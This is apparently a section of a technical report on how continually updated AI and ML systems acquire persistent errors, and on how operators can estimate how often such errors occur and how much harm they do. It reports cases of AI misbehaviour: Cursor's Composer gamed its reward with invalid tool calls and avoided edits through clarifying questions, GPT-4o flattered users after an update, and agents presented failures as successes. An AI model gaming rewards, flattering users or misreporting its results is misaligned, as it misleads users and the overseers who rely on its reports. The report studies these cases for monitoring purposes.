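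Adaptation can also hide a change in the data from a monitor that tracks the model's errors. After a lasting change, the adapting model's errors returned to normal within one 96-step forecast, while those of a frozen copy stayed high. This is the desired result if the weather really has changed, but if a sensor has broken and reads five degrees too high, the model has learned to predict the faulty readings, and comparing its predictions with those readings won't reveal the fault.

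Running a frozen copy beside the live model is therefore a useful precaution that takes little extra effort. Comparing the two shows where adaptation has changed the answers, but not which answer is right. In Han and colleagues' tests, the frozen copy also usually forecast better. When outcomes arrived late, as they would in real use, the adapting model did worse in 29 of 30 comparisons.

### How a wrong output becomes a label

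Suppose a model in an intensive care unit wrongly predicts that a patient will die. Doctors accept the prediction and move the patient from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. The hospital's records now show a correct prediction, and the next update trains the model to make more predictions like it. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, call this process error amplification.

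The feedback from a model's outputs to its labels depends on people following the model. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes automation bias, in which clinicians defer to an algorithm even when their own judgment would have been right. A bookkeeper who clicks "approve" too quickly in the invoice assistant has the same effect.

The measured error rate can improve while this happens. In a hypothetical group of 1,250 patients, all would survive with normal treatment. The model wrongly flags 250 of them (20%), and all 250 die as a result. The records then show 1,000 survivors, none of whom the model flagged, so its measured false-positive rate is zero even though every patient has a label.

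Adam and colleagues simulated the process with MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. They used about 31,000 samples, each with 48 features, to predict death within 48 hours. They trained models on the records from 1996 to 1998, then updated them each year and tested them on the next year's patients. Whenever a model wrongly predicted death, the simulation changed the training label to "died". This is a worst case, in which doctors always follow the model and the patient always dies as a result.

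How fast the models deteriorated depended on several choices:

- **The warning threshold.** Choosing the threshold with the best initial F1 score gave a false-positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a slightly lower initial score cut that rate to 9% and gave better average performance after 2002.
- **The size of the model.** With a false-positive rate of 20%, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, a simple linear method. At 10%, size made no clear difference.
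- **Discarding old data.** In a separate test on income data, frequent small updates did no more harm than larger, rarer ones if the researchers kept all the old training data. If each update used only a recent window, frequent updates were much worse.

Random corrections also helped more than a stricter threshold. Adam and colleagues compared two models that started with about the same number of false labels. One had a 20% false-positive rate, but random corrections kept half of its errors from affecting the labels. The other had a 10% rate, and all of its errors affected the labels. The model with random corrections deteriorated less. A stricter threshold removes only borderline mistakes, while random corrections also remove some confident ones.

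The false labels were difficult to find afterwards. The researchers tried three ways of ranking suspicious examples, and none did better than chance on a set of credit data. On the hospital data, the best remedy was the crude one of dropping every new example for which the model had predicted death.

A hospital would not see the problem in a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions but doctors don't see them, because the predictions can't influence treatment and so can't change the labels. The simulation assumes that doctors always follow the model, but few doctors do. It shows that errors can grow this way, but gives little idea of how fast they grow in a real hospital.

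### How much fresh human data limits the damage

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far a model's bias can grow when its outputs keep entering its training data. In each round, people add $m$ new labelled examples and the current model labels another $k$. The developer then retrains the model on everything collected so far. Suppose training never makes the model's bias differ from the bias in its training data by more than $\delta$. However many rounds follow, the model's bias stays within

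$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

of the bias in the original human data. If half of the new examples come from people, the factor is 2. If one in ten does, it is 10. Unlike the self-training bound by Kumar and colleagues, this one doesn't grow with the number of rounds, because new human labels keep arriving.

The value of $\delta$ depends on how the model turns probabilities into answers. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of female healthcare workers, two-thirds nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the photos to tell them apart. A model that always picks the likelier label labels them all nurses, so $\delta$ is at least one-third. A model that samples from its probabilities labels two-thirds of them nurses, which preserves the original balance. Their experiments with language models supported this. Training the models on their own text increased toxicity and repetition, but much less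 with sampling than with beam search, which looks for the most probable text.

In one of their image experiments, retraining improved accuracy while increasing the bias. An operator who monitored only accuracy would have seen steady progress.

The bound makes two demanding assumptions, that the inputs come from the same distribution in every round and that the human labels are free of the model's influence. A bookkeeper's hasty approvals would therefore count towards $k$, not $m$. Like Kumar and colleagues' bound, this bound doesn't limit how long any one mistake can last. The bound is still a reason to record where each label came from. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began watermarking machine translations so they could avoid training on them later.

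### Retraining after a successful warning

A model's correct predictions can also make its labels misleading when people act on them. If a hospital's model correctly predicts that a patient will deteriorate, and doctors prevent it, the records show a warning followed by no deterioration. Retraining on those records then teaches the model that patients like this one are safe. The review *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updates on such data can remove useful signals from a model. Adam and colleagues deliberately left this case out of their study.

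*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, a conference poster by Adam Colacci and colleagues, examines the retraining of CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted deterioration among patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed records for 100 consecutive alerts, then simulated retraining under different assumptions about how often an alert saves a patient. The assumption closest to what they observed was that 10% of alerts do.

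In the simulation that varied this figure, the model detected 70% of the patients who would deteriorate. At 10%, alerts would therefore remove 7 of every 100 deteriorations from the records. At 50%, they would remove 35. Colacci and colleagues estimate that for CHARTwatch each retraining would lower the AUC by less than 2%, but that the losses add up. (AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

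The effect of a single update therefore looks small in this hospital, and a test after the first retraining might miss it. However, these numbers come from one hospital and a simulation. The survey responses also suggest that influence varies from case to case. Clinicians had expected the deterioration in 36 of the alerts, agreed with the alert in 30 and disagreed in 34.

Removing every patient who had an alert but did not deteriorate appeared to reduce the damage. But it also removes all the ordinary false alarms, since nobody can tell from the records whether a patient was saved or was never in danger. A model retrained without those patients would have few examples from which to learn to avoid false alarms.

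### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a random part of the population for which nobody sees or acts on the model's output. Its labels show what happens without the model's influence, so the operator can use them to measure errors and to retrain the model. In an invoice system, the bookkeeper might choose the currency for 5% of invoices before the assistant's draft appears. If the assistant would have used dollars for 4% of those invoices and the bookkeeper used dollars for 2%, the operator has a reason to investigate.

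In medicine, people in the holdout group may miss out on important help if the model works. A small group leaves the retrained model inaccurate for everyone else, and a large one withholds the model from more people. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) shows that with a well-chosen group size, the total harm from these two effects can grow in proportion to $N^{2/3}$ for a population of $N$ people. A population eight times as large then has only about four times the total harm, or half as much per person. The paper also gives methods for estimating the best size and demonstrates them on a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

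A holdout group can be too small to reveal a rare error. If the German client gets twelve invoices a year and the group contains 5% of all invoices, there is a 54% chance that it will include none of that client's invoices that year. The operator could sample each client's invoices separately, but would then need a much larger group. The group can also lose its independence from the model, because a doctor who has seen hundreds of the model's warnings may start to judge patients in the holdout group the same way.

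Adam and colleagues suggest that hospitals take a random sample of patients and record the clinician's opinion of each one just before and just after the clinician sees the model's prediction. This measures how often the model changes clinicians' minds and lets the operator leave doubtful cases out of the next update. Patients still benefit from the model, but the records don't show what would have happened without it.

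### Composer's broken tool calls and avoided edits

Cursor retrains its programming model, Composer, on its users' behaviour as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues reported in March 2026 that each cycle collects billions of tokens from user interactions and turns users' responses into rewards. They describe two faults that Composer learned.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally left invalid calls out of the training data. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Its own outputs determined which failures got a label, so the training data made it look better than it was. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

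The other, subtler fault was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues say that editing rates would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. They noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

The editing rate was useful to monitor because it didn't depend on users' approval. The share of Composer's edits that users keep could have risen during the fault. Suppose 80 of 100 tasks are easy and users keep 95% of the edits on them, while 20 are risky and users keep half. Overall, users keep 86%. If the model stops editing on the risky tasks, that figure rises to 95%, even though the model now helps with fewer tasks.

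Cursor also reports gains from a test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. The updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether either fault was present during the test. They also give no margins of error, and the account comes from the company that sells the model.

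They argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use because users trying to get work done will notice it. That seems plausible for broken code, but less so for a polite question that delays an edit, and it was Cursor's monitoring that eventually caught that fault.

The account omits how long either fault lasted and how many releases it affected. At one release every five hours, a fault that takes a week to find could affect more than 30 versions. If each version made 1% fewer edits than the last, the edit rate would be nearly 30% lower by the end of the week, but comparing each version with its predecessor would show a drop of only 1%.

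### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is easier to date because it was a single release. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, and the update made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
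| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | A return to the earlier version begins, and takes about 24 hours |

The fault therefore reached users for about five days, with some mitigation for the last two. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a short fault could affect many conversations.

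The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. In these cases, the label accurately records what the user liked but is a poor guide to whether the answer was good.

The same preference weakened the tests before release. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The model also did well on automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' responses were positive. More users or a longer trial with the same ratings might not have changed that decision. A more direct test of sycophancy would have been a fixed set of probes in which the user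 is clearly wrong, with someone other than the user scoring the model's answers.

Restoring the old weights ended the fault in the model, but the conversations from those five days still existed. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory of a user makes sycophancy worse in some cases. Memories saved during those days could outlast the rollback, and so could ratings from the same period if they enter a later round of training. OpenAI's two posts don't mention removing either.

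## Estimating how often persistent errors occur and how much harm they do

An operator who finds a persistent error in a live system needs to know how common such errors are and whether they do enough harm to be worth fixing. Frequency is the number of persistent wrong adaptations per stated unit. Severity is the total harm that one of them does while it lasts, measured against the same system without it.

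### What to count

Suppose the invoice assistant makes 2,000 updates and produces 10,000 outputs in a month. One email teaches it the wrong currency for the German client. The profile refresh then writes three more copies of the false note, and 12 invoices come out in dollars. Another email teaches it a wrong tax rule, which spoils 188 quotations. The operator could report the month in three ways:

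| What the operator counts | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty updates | 5 | 2.5 per 1,000 updates |
| Distinct errors | 2 | 1 per 1,000 updates |
| Affected outputs | 200 | 20 per 1,000 outputs |

The rate of faulty updates is useful for improving how the assistant learns, and the number of distinct errors is useful for planning repairs. The error rate per output measures how often customers encounter errors. A reader who has updates in mind could easily misinterpret "the error rate was 2%" if the report doesn't specify 2% of what.

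Failures can also share a cause. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) is a record of one agent's memory software in daily use. Between 2 July and 30 August 2026, 85 of the software's 78,933 automatic calls failed, or about 1 in 930. But the failures fell into four groups, and 20 of them were text-encoding faults on the first day. The record also counts only technical failures, so a call that stored a false note without a technical problem counted as a success.

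An error rate can look alarming when it is calculated only over the cases where the error can occur. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined how two personal agents stored proposals in long-term memory when the user had never acknowledged them. The agents recorded 86–100% of the proposals they stored as confirmed facts. If such proposals made up 1 in 200 entries in a real memory, this error would affect at most 0.5% of the entries.

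### Sampling real updates

To estimate how often a live system learns something wrong, the operator picks real updates at random and forks the system at each one. The operator has to pick them as they arrive, because forking requires a copy of the system's state from just before the update.

Suppose the operator tests 200 updates in this way. Six turn out to be wrong, and two of those still have a measurable effect after 100 later updates. The estimates are then:

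| Result | Share of updates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Still wrong after 100 updates | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small counts. They imply that a system making 2,000 updates a month could be acquiring from about 5 to 70 persistent errors a month. The share of wrong updates that persist is even less certain. Two of the six wrong updates persisted, which is 33%, with an interval from 10% to 70%. Replaying the six errors in many more forks would show more precisely how long each one lasts, but the sample would still include only six of the system's errors.

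If no update in the sample is wrong, the operator can use the rule of three to set a 95% upper limit on the error rate. When the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent updates is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. The limit is therefore about 1.5% after 200 clean updates, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

These calculations assume that the updates are independent. If the 200 updates come from 20 clients, ten from each, and errors in updates for the same client have a correlation of 0.2, the sample gives only as precise an estimate as about 71 independent updates would. Sampling one update from each of 200 clients avoids this problem.

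They also assume that the test of each update is right. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless updates, 200 tests produce about ten false findings, more than the six in the example. Retesting every flagged update with new random seeds and new questions would remove most of them. Asking each question several times helps too, as Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found by comparing two versions of Llama on about 2,000 exam questions. A quarter of the questions that seemed to have changed when each model answered once showed no reliable change over ten answers. Single answers also missed 42% of the questions that had changed reliably. (The paper's totals for the Llama pair don't agree with each other, so these figures are approximate.)

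Finally, the operator shouldn't judge an update on the data that led to its approval. If a developer tries many candidate updates and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is luck. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) approved every update that improved a small conventional classifier's score on validation data (examples kept out of training), then scored it again on data that had played no part in the choice. Across five collections of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the approved updates scored the same as or worse than the model they replaced.

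Of the updates that seemed to gain half a point or less, 38% to 64% were false improvements, while none of the 726 that seemed to gain more than five points were. If those 726 updates were independent, the rule of three puts the rate of false improvements among such large gains below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence.

Sunaryono's remedy splits the data into three parts, chooses a candidate on two and tests it on the third, then repeats this until each part has served once as the test set. It approves the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set margin. This cut the share of false improvements to at most 1.7%. These rates are per approved update and don't account for persistence. They also apply to updates chosen from a list of candidates, whereas the invoice assistant learns from whatever arrives.

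### Errors that outlast the observation

Some errors will still be active when the study ends, so the operator knows only the minimum time they lasted. Leaving them out, or counting them as ending with the study, makes errors look shorter-lived than they are.

The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier survival curve from medical statistics. At each point where some errors end, the operator divides the number that end, $d_i$, by the number still active and under observation just before, $r_i$. The estimated share of errors that last beyond $n$ updates is

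$$S(n) = \prod_{n_i \le n}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{r_i}\right)$$

Suppose the operator follows ten errors and four end after 20 updates. Two others entered the system late, so the study stops following them after 50 updates, while they are still active. Of the remaining four, one ends after 80 updates and three are still active after 100. The estimated share of errors still active after 100 updates is $0.6 \times 0.75 = 45\%$. Leaving out the two late errors gives 3 of 8, or 38%, and counting them as ended gives 30%.

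The method assumes that observation stops for reasons unrelated to how long an error would have lasted. This assumption fails if the operator rolls the system back to an earlier version whenever an error becomes serious, because serious errors may also be the ones that would have lasted longest. An operator who wants to know how long errors last in normal operation, rollbacks included, should count a rollback as the end of any error it removes.

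The curve also can't give an average lifetime if many errors outlast the study, because the average depends on the longest-lived errors and the study doesn't observe when those end. It is safer to report the share of errors that last at least 100 or 1,000 updates.

### Auditing the updates or auditing the system today

Sampling updates shows which errors a system acquires. An operator could also examine the whole system and list every error now active. The two audits can give very different results for the same system.

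Suppose one update in 1,000 is wrong. Of these errors, 90% last 10 updates and 10% last 1,000. The average number active at any moment is the rate at which errors arise multiplied by how long they last:

| | Short-lived errors | Long-lived errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors created | 90% | 10% |
| Lifetime | 10 updates | 1,000 updates |
| Average number active | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| Share of active errors | 8% | 92% |

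An audit of updates would find mostly brief errors, but almost all the errors found by auditing the system at a random moment would be durable, because durable errors last a hundred times as long. The average lifetime is 109 updates among all errors created, but 918 among those active at a random moment.

Finding long-lived errors takes much less work by auditing assistants at one moment than by sampling updates. Finding ten by sampling updates would take about 100,000 forks. If the operator runs 1,000 separate assistants, each with its own memory, about 100 long-lived errors are active at any time. Dividing those 100 errors by 1,000 assistants, and then by an error's lifetime of 1,000 updates, gives the rate at which they arise, 1 in 10,000 updates.

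That calculation needs each error's full lifetime, but an auditor can see only the error's age so far, which on average is half its lifetime. The calculation also needs a system that has been running for a long time. Only 200 updates after launch, no error can be more than 200 updates old, and long-lived errors would make up about 69% of active errors.

An audit at a single point in time is an unreliable way for an operator to find out why the system learns false things. It would direct nearly all the operator's attention to whatever produces durable errors, even though nine out of ten mistakes may have another cause.

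### New errors behind a better score

A change in average accuracy is a poor measure of harm because new successes cancel out new errors. If an update raises the number of correct drafts in a fixed set of 100 from 80 to 85, it may have corrected 5 drafts and spoiled none, or corrected 15 and spoiled 10.

Researchers have studied this problem under the name "backward compatibility", a term from software engineering. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) use two scores in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*. The first is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. If the update spoiled ten drafts, this is 70 of 80, or 87.5%. The second is the share of the new model's mistakes that the old model also made, which is 5 of 15, or 33%. The other two-thirds of the new model's mistakes are new, so the people who check the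 drafts have had no chance to get used to them.

The rate of new errors also depends on the denominator. Ten new errors are 10% of all the drafts and 12.5% of those that used to be right, the measure Sheng and Lu (2026) use in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They are also 40% of the drafts that changed. This is close to the "harmful fraction" in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), which includes only predictions whose accuracy changed.

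In one experiment, Srivastava and colleagues used a larger dataset to update a model that reads printed characters, after deliberately mixing up some similar characters in the new data. Average accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. They then considered a hypothetical company that uses the model to catch fake receipts by looking for misspelt brand names. The estimated chance of misreading "Nlke", and so missing the fake, rose from 55% to 86%.

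Some new errors after an update come from randomness in training rather than from what the model learned in the update. When Srivastava and colleagues trained a simple credit-risk model twice on identical data with different random seeds, the second model misclassified an average of 5.5% of the cases that the first had classified correctly. An operator should therefore measure how often new errors arise by chance and count only errors above that rate as harm from the update.

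Cacioli compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3 on 2,000 exam questions. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points overall, with 15.3% of the questions reliably improving and 12.7% reliably getting worse. But when he shuffled the version labels at random, similar numbers of questions often appeared to get worse, so the 12.7% could be due to chance.

The most direct recent evidence on clinical models comes from Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*. They used glucose readings from 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes to predict which weeks would bring repeated episodes of severely high blood sugar, and retrained the model five times as new patients arrived. Between consecutive versions, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped, depending on the dataset and patient group, and average scores did not always show these changes.

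A flip in this study can be a new error or a correction, so 7% is an upper limit on new errors. Retraining also helped overall. In the analysis by sex, the average AUC was 0.65 for a model retrained on all past data and 0.61 for one that was never updated. An operator who refused every update to avoid new errors would have left more existing errors uncorrected.

### From bad outputs to harm

The persistence curve gives most of what is needed to calculate severity. Let $\Delta_n$ be the extra chance of a bad output after $n$ later updates, and $m_n$ the number of relevant outputs before the next update. If people act on a share $a$ of the bad outputs, and each of those costs $c$, the expected harm is

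$$H = a\,c\sum_n m_n\,\Delta_n$$

Suppose the German client gets one invoice a month, and the dollar error raises the chance of a wrong currency by 0.88 in the first month and by 0.44, 0.22 and 0.11 in the next three, after which someone removes it. That adds up to an expected 1.65 extra wrong invoices. If the client pays half of these without noticing, and each wrong payment costs €300 to sort out, the expected cost of the error is about €250.

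An error that spoils more outputs isn't necessarily worse. Compare two errors:

| | Wrong bank account on invoices | Wrong date format in reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs affected by the rule | 50 | 100,000 |
| Share spoiled | 20% | 0.1% |
| Bad outputs | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of each | €500 | €10 |
| Total harm | €5,000 | €1,000 |

If every bad output did the same harm, the date error would do ten times as much total harm as the bank account error. If a wrong bank account is fifty times as bad as a wrong date format, the bank account error does five times as much. The ranking changes when this ratio passes 10, so the operator only needs to know that the ratio is well above 10.

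The chance that people act on a bad output may change after an update. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes earlier research in which people learned when they could trust a model, and an update then made that knowledge unreliable. Their joint performance with the model dropped sharply and recovered only as they learned how the updated model behaved. A new error where the model used to be right is therefore likely to do the most harm soon after it appears.

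Whether to subtract an update's benefits from its harm depends on which decision the operator faces. Suppose the assistant learned "dollars" and the client's new address from the same email, and having the new address saved €400 in returned post. If the operator must accept or reject the whole update, they should subtract the €400 from the €250 lost to the currency error, which leaves a net gain of €150. But if they can delete the currency note and keep the address, the full €250 is an avoidable loss.

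Going back to an earlier version can also undo improvements. Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of questions most at risk of a new error to the previous model. Of the three examples they highlight, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a programming test with 164 problems. In the other two, the loss of correct new answers roughly cancelled out the repaired errors.

Even removing a single false record may restore little of the lost performance. *StateWise* (2026) tested an agent on 150 cases with one memory record correct, corrupted or missing. On a measure of task outcomes, the agent scored 80.7% with the correct record, 45.3% with the record missing, and only modestly lower than that with the record corrupted. The false record lowered the score by more than 35 points compared with the correct one but did little harm compared with having no record, so anyone estimating severity should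 state which comparison they are using.

Costs also tend to be very uneven. Suppose the six faulty updates in the sample of 200 cost €5, €10, €10, €25, €50 and €5,000. The average over all 200 updates is €25.50, but without the most expensive error it would be €0.50. A random sample of this size could easily miss such an error. The operator can reduce this risk by testing more of the updates that involve payments and weighting the results by each group's share of all updates. If payment updates are 5% of the total, and the operator finds errors in 4 of 100 payment updates and 2 of 100 others, the estimated overall error rate is $0.05 \times 4\% + 0.95 \times 2\% = 2.1\%$.

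*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) gives a real example of one expensive lesson. An agent that collected data page by page had learned to stop when a page held fewer items than the page limit. It assumed a limit of 20, but the actual default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and missed everything else. After the developers rewrote this lesson by hand, the success rate on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. (Other results may have changed between the two runs, so the lesson may not explain the whole gain.)

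Many organisations would use a severity scale with levels such as minor, serious and critical. The scale is useful for deciding who must respond, but its levels can't replace estimates of harm in the calculation. A level-4 error isn't necessarily twice as bad as a level-2 error, so multiplying the level by a frequency gives a number with no clear meaning.

The US Food and Drug Administration allows some changes to medical AI models after approval if the manufacturer sets them out in advance in a predetermined change control plan. Bilionis and colleagues note, however, that retraining after deployment is reported for few approved devices. They propose measures of accuracy, stability and fairness, but no scale for harm to patients.

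### When one group bears the harm

An update can reduce total harm while leaving a few people much worse off. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated this with 78,475 visits to a hospital emergency department. The model ranked patients three hours after arrival by how likely they were to need admission, and the 20% with the highest scores went on an alert list. The researchers compared ordinary retraining with an update that added laboratory results, which about 17% of the patients didn't have. They repeated the comparison with 100,000 visits to a second hospital.

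| Admitted patients on the alert list | Retrained on old inputs | Updated with lab results | Updated, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, no lab results | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| First hospital, all patients | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Second hospital, no lab results | 22.6% | 4.9% | 22.4% |
| Second hospital, all patients | 37.8% | 40.6% | 40.1% |

The updated model found more of the patients who needed admission, but it nearly stopped finding those without lab results. It had correctly learned that untested patients are usually less ill, and its risk estimates for them even became more accurate on average. But the model now ranked them below patients with results, so an untested patient who really was ill dropped off the list. Retraining on similar records would presumably reproduce this pattern, so the harm could last through many updates.

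In a typical test at the first hospital, the update reduced the number of admitted patients without lab results on the list from 167 to about 38. For each of these patients it lost, the list gained about three admitted patients with results. The update is clearly beneficial if missing any patient is equally harmful, but it does net harm if missing an untested patient is more than about three times as harmful as missing a tested one. That could be true if doctors are already watching the tested patients and the alert is the only warning about the others. The study used past records, so it can't show what an alert would have changed.

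In this case the operator doesn't have to settle the question, because separate thresholds for patients with and without results removed nearly all the loss while barely reducing overall performance. But a correction for one group can still leave part of that group worse off, as it did for Black patients without results at the first hospital. Of those admitted, the list caught 14.2% after ordinary retraining, 3.9% after the update and 11.7% with separate thresholds.

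Bilionis and colleagues also found that some groups were affected more than others. They called a patient's predictions unstable if more than a fifth of them flipped during retraining. This was true of 5.4% of children from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. With 496 participants, this gap amounts to only a few children, but they saw similar patterns in several datasets.

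An operator can't check every group. The most useful to check are those the update treats differently, such as patients who lack the new data or clients whose emails the assistant can't read.

### Harm that nobody reports

User complaints understate how often errors occur because customers don't notice every mistake. A customer who never received a discount, for example, may not know it existed. Complaints can also make the average error look more severe than it is, because a customer who was overcharged is more likely to complain than one who got a slightly clumsy reminder.

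The system may not report the problem either. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes an eight-week review of an agent platform in commercial use. The review found failures that the model had presented as plausible successes. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers planted false values in an agent's memory and asked the model to find what had gone wrong. Without feedback, it found nothing wrong in two-thirds of the cases.

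Two independent ways of finding errors can give a rough idea of how many both miss. Suppose customers report 30 errors in a month, a random audit finds 20, and 3 appear on both lists. The audit found 3 of the 30 errors that customers reported, or 10%. If it also found 10% of all errors, there are about 200 in total. This is probably too low, because obvious errors are more likely to appear on both lists. With only 3 matches, the estimate is also very rough.

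### When raters disagree

A wrong currency is easy to recognise, but competent people may disagree about whether an email is too blunt or a medical summary leaves out something important. When bad outputs are rare, even careful raters can produce a badly inflated rate. Suppose 1% of outputs are bad, and raters catch 90% of those but also reject 3% of the good ones. They will mark

$$0.01 \times 90\% + 0.99 \times 3\% = 3.9\%$$

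of the outputs as bad, nearly four times the true rate.

Comparing forked copies reduces this problem because the raters reject good outputs from both copies. If the raters don't know which copy produced which output, most of their mistakes cancel when the operator subtracts one rate from the other. In this example, the measured difference would be 87% of the true difference.

When raters disagree about severity, the operator should do the calculation separately with each rater's estimates instead of averaging them. If one rater thinks a wrong bank account is 5 times as harmful as a wrong date format, and another thinks it is 50 times as harmful, they may fix the errors in a different order, and an average would hide that. The disagreement matters only if it changes the ranking, in which case the operator needs better evidence about the harm the disputed mistake does, such as records of earlier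 cases.

### Missing figures from deployed systems

There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how often persistent errors arise in a deployed, continually updating system, or how severe they are on average. Companies may well have these figures in their own records.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) comes closest to estimating how often persistent errors occur. In this study of real ChatGPT memories, a language model rated how accurately each entry reflected what the user had written. The mean ratings ranged from 3.4 to 4.25, depending on which part of the user's history the model compared the entry with. The study concludes that most entries were faithful, although ChatGPT sometimes inferred slightly more than a message supported. But a mean rating doesn't give the share of entries that were false, and the ratings don't show how long a false entry lasted or whether it affected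 an answer. An entry can also match what the user wrote and be out of date a month later.

Public accounts of known faults also leave out important numbers. OpenAI didn't say what share of answers the GPT-4o fault affected, and neither OpenAI nor Cursor estimated how much their models' faults harmed users.

Poor record-keeping is probably one reason for the gap, because an operator without a list of updates has nothing to sample from. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) recommends logging every time an agent writes, reads, changes or deletes a memory. It reports that agent developers almost never analyse such logs, although doing so is standard in database engineering.

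Most benchmarks don't measure how often persistent errors occur or how much harm they do. In *MemDoctor*, a false value planted in memory raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 80% of the false values were still in memory when the conversation ended. These figures could help estimate severity, but planted errors can't be used to estimate frequency.

Benchmarks also contain a larger share of difficult cases than ordinary use does, because easy cases don't distinguish one system from another. Suppose an assistant learns something false from 10% of ambiguous emails and 0.1% of ordinary ones. On a benchmark where half the emails are ambiguous, it learns something false from about 5% of them. In an office where 1% are ambiguous, the rate is about 0.2%, 25 times lower. A benchmark can also underestimate the error rate if it leaves out a common source of trouble, such as forwarded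 quotations. Srivastava and colleagues similarly warn that new errors on a test set may involve examples that users rarely meet.

An operator who knows the error rate for each kind of email can reweight a benchmark to match the office's mix. But the rates may still not carry over, because a live assistant also learns from its own earlier outputs, and copies that learn separately become different systems. Hatherley describes how two hospitals could start with the same model, update it on their own patients and later get different diagnoses for identical cases. A rate measured at one hospital is a reasonable first guess for the other, but the second would still need to sample its own updates.
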